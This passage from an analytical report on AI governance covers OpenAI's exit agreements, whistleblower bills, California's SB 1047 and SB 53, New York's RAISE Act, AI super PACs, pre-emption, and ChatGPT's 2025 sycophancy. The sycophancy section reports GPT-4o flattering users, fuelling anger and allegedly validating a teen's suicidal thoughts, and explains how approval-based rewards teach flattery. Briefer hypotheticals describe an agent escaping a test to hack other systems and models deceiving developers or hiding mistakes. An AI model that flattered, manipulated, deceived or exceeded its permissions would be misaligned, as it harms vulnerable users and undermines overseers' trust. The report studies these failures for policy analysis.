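The first demand also had better evidence behind it, because readers could compare Altman's statement with a contract and a signature. The letter described risks only in general terms. Platformer observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also suggested that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from saying more,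 which meant they could not share the evidence they needed to win the freedom to speak.

The exit terms also threatened people who had no particular interest in AI safety. Every OpenAI employee would leave one day, and most relied on equity for a large part of their pay. People inside the company told Vox that its report had caused a "firestorm". Recruits comparing job offers would have had reason to value OpenAI's equity less. Staff protests had helped Altman get his job back after the board fired him in November 2023, so he knew how much influence employees could have. OpenAI was also already losing prominent researchers. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on long-term AI risks, had announced their departures days before the Vox report, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

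Kwon's account helps a little to separate these explanations. If the company noticed the clause in April, it could have dropped it just as easily then, but it released nobody until after the press and the staff found out. Publicity and staff anger therefore seem to explain the timing, while OpenAI could give in so completely because it had little to lose. Kwon may also be right that a fix was already under way, in which case the scandal only sped it up.

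### Was it simply a legal problem?

OpenAI may have dropped the terms because its lawyers doubted that a court would enforce them. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". IT Brew (2024) noted that it is often unclear how far companies can enforce non-disparagement clauses, and that the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that protects workers' rights, had severely restricted them.

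Liability was probably part of why OpenAI dropped the terms, but it does not by itself explain why the company acted that week. The terms had carried legal risk for years, and when a former employee brought in legal advice, OpenAI switched to a different threat instead of abandoning them. Publicity probably increased the risk, because former employees who had signed in isolation now knew that others had the same complaint. The concession was also easier to make because OpenAI may not have been able to enforce the clause it gave up.

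In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the government pays to some whistleblowers. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

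The complaint came too late to have caused the May release. It might have encouraged OpenAI to publish its whistleblower policy in October, although senators were also asking the company about its treatment of staff that summer. The SEC does not usually confirm or deny investigations, so outsiders have little evidence of the complaint's effect.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, a year after the Vox report. The bill's text lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Part of the case for it was that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging people from reporting to the government, as Senator Chris Coons's office said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

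The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close the legal gap that the letter's signatories had complained about. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a danger in good faith, without their having to prove that anyone broke the law, as Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would protect warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger, a lower bar than the catastrophic risk required by California's SB 53. Late amendments had narrowed SB 53's protections, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

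Those routes all lead to government or management. The bill would not protect an employee who took confidential information to a newspaper, so it would not fulfill the letter's fourth principle.

Supporters argue that AI workers should have the kind of whistleblower protection Congress has already given people in dangerous industries. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* cites nuclear and airline safety as examples. In finance, Congress acted only after disasters, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron fraud and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 crisis. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to act earlier this time because, they argue, the ways AI companies discourage reporting are already well documented.

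The bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it and had not advanced by June 2026, according to Legisletter. His office had announced that 22 groups were urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

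In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill to protest the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The whistleblower amendment was still waiting for a vote in late August, and Congress was still debating the defence bill in early December, The Washington Sun reported. OpenAI's executives had ended the exit terms with a memo, but the senators needed a committee to act or a larger bill to pass, and a dispute unrelated to AI delayed them.

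## AI safety bills in California and New York

State legislators got further than Congress, but only after they reduced what they required of labs. California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue a lab that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large labs to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with much larger fines than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to something close to California's law.

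### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to protect these models against theft, be able to shut them down promptly, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Outside auditors would have inspected each developer every year from 2026.

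SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised something similar in Seoul in May 2024. All three opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Opponents feared it would hamper innovation. The bill would also have let California's attorney general go to court over whether a model was too risky to release, a judgment the Seoul promise leaves to each company.

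Under the bill, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care, so a careful company that suffered an accident would have had a defence. Michigan Public (2024) described the liability more broadly, reporting that companies would have been liable for harms their models caused. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained on $200 million of computing power, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages.

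Legislators tightened some parts of the bill and loosened others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption for models that developers judged to be safe, and adding audits from 2028, which the final text moved up to 2026. The committee also proposed putting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, under a supervisory board. The final version dropped the division and kept only a nine-member board, as thezvi notes in *Guide to SB 1047*.

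### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that, regardless of how people used a model, the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

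These reasons are hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. That law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It doesn't distinguish between risky and harmless uses either. If his written objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. He more likely vetoed SB 1047 because it demanded too much of the companies, although by 2025 he also had an expert report to rely on.

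Three campaign groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on regulating frontier models from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published it in June 2025, with recommendations on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent evaluation. The group cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer, as a reason to make labs disclose what they know about risk.

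The report may have given Wiener a "green light", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The next month, he expanded his new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings. He kept the published safety plans, the whistleblower protections and a proposed public computing cluster from SB 1047, but left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

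Legislators made more cuts to the bill shortly before the final vote "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, even though the expert group had emphasised independent evaluation. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect an outside tester who reports a danger.

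Another late change narrowed the incidents that labs must report. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model's weights. Under SB 53, labs must report theft or loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without injuring anybody, the lab would therefore probably not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived its developer or done catastrophic damage.

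The state Senate had passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. It approved the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto.

Anthropic was the only leading lab on the committee's list of supporters, and no leading lab was listed by name among the opponents. The opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

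Anthropic wrote to the legislature that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. It warned that without the law, labs could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The letter could reflect a sincere interest in safety, but it could also reflect commercial interest, because the law would require Anthropic to change little and would stop rivals from doing less.

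### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. According to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed cutting the bill back after the tech industry lobbied against it. She signed the original bill in December, on condition that legislators adopt her changes the following year. She explained her changes in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

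The final text of New York's RAISE Act requires the same safety frameworks and model reports as California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final text also seems to drop the requirement for a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists that audit in the act as first signed. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from June 2026, shows an audit requirement in only one state frontier bill, SB 315, which Illinois legislators had just passed.

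New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services broader power to write rules than SB 53 gives any California agency.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (final text, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | State could seek damages if a developer broke its duties, including reasonable care | Fines only, for failures to disclose, report or follow the company's own framework | Fines for breaking the act's duties |
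| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Disclosure | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as SB 53, plus filings on ownership |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

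### What the state can enforce

SB 53 is binding, but much of what it requires a company to do comes from the company's own plan. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its published framework. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The attorney general could now take such an accusation to court, but would first have to show that the requirement at issue was in the framework OpenAI had published to comply with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote compliance documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies, which reduces the legal risk of those policies.

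Outsiders have few ways to check compliance in the meantime. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. New York's law will have only just taken effect by then, so no company could have violated its new requirements in 2026.

### Objections and replies

Hochul complained that the RAISE Act was vaguely worded, and trade associations said the same of SB 53, whose whistleblower clause protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", a phrase they considered subjective. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard was open to the same criticism, because it doesn't specify how many tests an engineer must run. But courts apply that standard to other industries, and SB 1047 listed factors for judging it, such as whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies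 with comparable models. thezvi argued that the bill mostly required labs to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This somewhat understates the bill's reach, because its ban on unreasonably risky releases would have applied whatever was in a company's policy.

Open models were harder to regulate because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and retrain the model, and the company cannot get it back. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer still controlled, but its duty of reasonable care extended to versions that other people had modified. Somebody who retrained the model became its legal developer only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original company could have been held responsible for those changes if it hadn't taken reasonable care against them.

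A supporter could reply that people predictably strip the safeguards from open models, and that only the original developer can weigh this risk before publishing the weights. That's fair, but it also means the bill would have discouraged some open releases, including useful ones. SB 53 mostly avoids the issue because it requires disclosure and sets no safety standard. The trade associations still wanted a clause clarifying that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.

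The associations called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also thought it unnecessary to send the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, and worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. SB 53 addresses some of these objections. The size of a fine depends on how serious the violation is, companies can agree on a different reporting schedule, and an ordinary system card satisfies the duty to report on a new model if it contains the required information. The fear of theft is more reasonable, and the law can only instruct officials to limit access.

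The associations had a better argument about which companies the law covers. They pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company much smaller than the American giants, had built a very capable model, and they quoted the expert group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto. But legislators wanted to spare start-ups the cost of compliance, and they could not do that while also covering every small company with a dangerous model. As a compromise, they had the state's technology department recommend new definitions each year.

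### Why the lighter bills became law

Disclosure costs a lab much less than liability. The largest single fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company big enough to face it. SB 1047 would have exposed a careless lab to damages that grew with the harm. In the earlier worked example, the lab heeded the warning once it had to bear a larger share of the damage. SB 1047 would have raised that share, while SB 53 barely changes it. A lenient law may also help companies forestall a stricter one.

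Governors have to weigh credit for protecting the public against the risk of driving away an industry. Newsom noted early in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Moving might not have helped these companies much, because both California bills define a developer by the model it trains, not by where its offices are. But the state could still lose jobs and tax revenue if companies left in protest.

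Few leading labs have their headquarters in New York, so this fear explains less of what Hochul did. Lobbying and a wish to match California's rules explain it better. Her arrangement also let her announce an AI safety law in December and give the industry relief in March.

Both states acted where Congress had not. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A federal law overriding the state laws became the obvious goal for companies that disliked them.

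### The political committees

In August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). The network supports light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws.

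By April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks the filings, counts $75.1 million raised by the group's four committees. The rest may include pledges, or money held by the group's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

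The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit related to the network in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU (2026) reported. By 2026, senior figures at another leading lab were financing a campaign against the state rules that Anthropic was paying to defend.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher.

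Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a moratorium on building data centres, so his win over Bores shouldn't be read as a verdict on the Act. The side opposing Bores got another supporter of the same law, and the side backing him lost despite spending nearly twice as much. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, though Calvin has an obvious interest in that account.

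The spending may have been meant to frighten other legislators more than to beat Bores. The evidence on whether it frightened them is mixed. Illinois passed SB 315 during the same campaign. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won his election to the state senate after openly criticising the industry's money. But there would be no public record of a legislator who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill.

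Elsewhere the network often avoided mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of its committees spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI. This fits Culpepper's account of business influence, in which companies do better when voters are not paying attention. The attack on Bores instead drew attention to AI and made his race the country's most prominent fight over it.

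AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost, which suggests that the national mood mattered more than either side's view of AI. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a win proves little. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

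### Federal pre-emption

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to have the federal government override them, which is called federal pre-emption. In summer 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, then shortened it to five years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute.

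Congress returned to the idea in June 2026, this time offering something in exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, probably including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

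In return, large developers would have had to follow federal rules similar to the states' laws and hire a licensed outside auditor every six months. Labs would also have had to report some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. The draft went further than California's law on both audits and incident reporting, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. One safety group still told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

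The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. They limited how much state law it would override, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged improvements but still objected to the bill's override of state law and its lack of any route for whistleblowers. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

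In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, argued for uniform standards instead of fifty sets of state rules. For frontier safety, that argument is weaker than it was in 2025 because Hochul's amendments removed most of the differences between New York's law and California's. It gets stronger if other states follow Illinois and add their own audits.

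The dispute was still open at the end of November 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that had contested every federal pre-emption move since December 2025, maintained that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can override them, but its members would first have to agree on what federal safeguards to give the states in return.

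## ChatGPT's flattery and harm to users in 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT users saw an alignment failure when an update to the GPT-4o model made the chatbot flatter them and agree with almost anything. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

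Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits quirks in the people who rate its answers, so that the answers look better without being better. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the model was not behaving as its developer intended.

### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of data, then trains it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the company scores them using reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

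Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, because some people dislike criticism. A flattering reply scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on ratings. These numbers are invented to show how a small change in the weights given to the two scores can reverse which reply wins.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
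|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A developer who raised the weight from 30% to 40% would see no harm, but raising it by the same amount again would teach the model to flatter.

OpenAI's early explanation was similar. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer immediately but may not discover for months that it was bad advice.

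### Why OpenAI released the update

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both measured whether people were pleased, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people too much.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable quantitative results over the testers'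 impressions.

OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". That decision was more forgivable than the one executives made in 2026, when they put release dates ahead of explicit staff warnings about the monitoring of tests, because the testers in 2025 had only a vague feeling and no measurement to support it. Still, a company that employs experts to notice what its tests miss has to be willing to delay a release when the experts notice something.

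### Four days to a rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published a detailed explanation, which Willison (2025) welcomed after criticising OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin".

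OpenAI withdrew the update even faster than it had backed down over its exit agreements, and doing so also required little sacrifice. The company already had a working older model, and restoring it gave rivals no lead. Users could show the problem with a screenshot, so OpenAI could not easily dispute it.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approved updates. It would test for sycophancy before release and block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. On the five-grade scale, the rollback was a changed practice and the rest were promises. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but can't easily tell if it listens to its testers.

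### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing them. OpenAI released the faulty update two weeks after Adam's death, so it cannot have contributed. The lawsuit is about GPT-4o's normal behavior, which makes it a more serious challenge to the company than the faulty update was.

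The parents allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and kept the conversation going while self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. The center advised the family's lawyers, so this is one side's account, but if the flags are as described, OpenAI's systems detected the danger and the product did not act on it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also argues OpenAI had the technology to cut off such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

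OpenAI replied in court on 25 November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' figures could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still say harmful things in between. It is harder for a court to decide whether Adam would have lived if the product had been designed differently.

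OpenAI changed its products much sooner than it answered in court. On the day the parents sued, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It announced parental controls a week later and released them on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. On 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI announced that it would also estimate users' ages from their behaviour so it could give minors a more restricted version.

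By late January 2026, age prediction was running in most markets, according to OpenAI (2026). The company said age prediction supported its plans for a version of ChatGPT that gives adults more freedom. The system that protects teenagers therefore also helps OpenAI loosen its rules for adults, and it probably faced less internal resistance than a safeguard that only restricted the product.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reported. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint handling and paused them all until a new judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported combining the cases and the Raines had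 opposed it, perhaps because their case was older and they had more to lose from waiting.

The new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group of cases had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

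### How officials responded

Officials were already concerned about chatbots and children when the Raines sued. The day before, 44 attorneys general had warned a dozen AI companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. Several official responses came within weeks of the lawsuit.

| Date | Official response | Days after the Raine lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI that its safeguards had not worked | 10 |
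| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect minors | 16 |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, on companion chatbots | 48 |

The letter from California and Delaware carried particular weight because both states' attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and a dozen other companies specifically about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and asked them to commit to safeguards by mid-January.

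SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they might otherwise think it is, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Companies must also ensure that users they know to be minors are reminded at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, which SB 53 does not allow. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam died, so the Raine case did not inspire it, though it may have helped it pass. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He feared that it would amount to a total ban.

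Warnings about future loss of control brought slower results than reports of harm to users. SB 53 became law 30 months after the pause letter, and only after the veto of SB 1047. SB 243 was signed less than nine months after it was introduced, and about a year after the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI company, which concerned Character.AI rather than ChatGPT.

The difference is smaller if one looks only at the final laws, which Newsom signed within two weeks of each other. But because the harm had identifiable victims, people could act without a new law. Parents could sue for negligence, which nobody can do over a catastrophe that has not happened, and attorneys general could use consumer protection statutes.

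Even regulators concerned with more advanced risks have used consumer protection. Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC opened a wider investigation of AI companies in September 2026 over potential harm to consumers. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents about recent safety incidents.

State lawsuits have also made old voluntary promises legally relevant. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. As evidence, they cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also argue that sycophancy manipulates users into dependence. If the states win, companies could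 face penalties for breaking safety promises, though they may respond by promising less.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had presented as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and within 24 hours the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that some people had grown attached to the old model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

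That was faster than the April rollback and went in the opposite direction. Nineteen days before the Raines sued over GPT-4o, customers were pressing OpenAI for more of it. Flattery was not their only reason. Some told OpenAI that they needed time to move creative work to a new model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth, which is not the same as dishonesty. But users may find it hard to tell warmth from dishonesty, and OpenAI had shown in April that its own trials could not reliably do so.

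On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (#keep4o movement, 2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust", and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions. This time OpenAI went ahead with its decision despite the objections.

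OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even 0.1% would be half a million people. Most users also had no access to GPT-4o by then, because OpenAI had restored it only for those who paid.

Fear of liability may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI announced the retirement the day before the hearing on combining the lawsuits, but it did not give safety or the lawsuits as a reason. It also kept the model available to outside developers at first, which it would be less likely to do if it considered the model too dangerous to use. The simpler explanation is that keeping the model would have benefited OpenAI much less in February than in August, because most customers had stopped using it.

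### What reputation rewards

OpenAI acted quickly to protect its reputation in both April and August 2025, first removing a flattering model and then restoring a less flattering one. Users objected to flattery when it was crude enough to make the product irritating or absurd, but many were content with a subtler form. A company that follows its customers' wishes will therefore fix the failures they notice and dislike, but may keep those they enjoy.

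ChatGPT's flattery weakens the argument that customers will reward safer labs, because someone whom a chatbot encourages in a delusion may rate it highly and keep paying. The people most likely to object are relatives, who often learn about the conversations only after something has gone wrong. The Raines, who sued OpenAI, and the attorneys general pushed the company towards safeguards because they judged ChatGPT by what happened to its users rather than by whether users liked it.

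OpenAI may have eventually satisfied both groups by making its newer models warmer while adding protections for minors, which would support the case for market incentives. However, the evidence that these models are warm without being sycophantic comes largely from OpenAI. The case for market incentives is also weaker for the kind of failure that worries alignment researchers most. If a model hides its mistakes well, users won't see anything to complain about, and their approval may train the next version to hide mistakes better.

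## The European Union's code of practice and its enforcement

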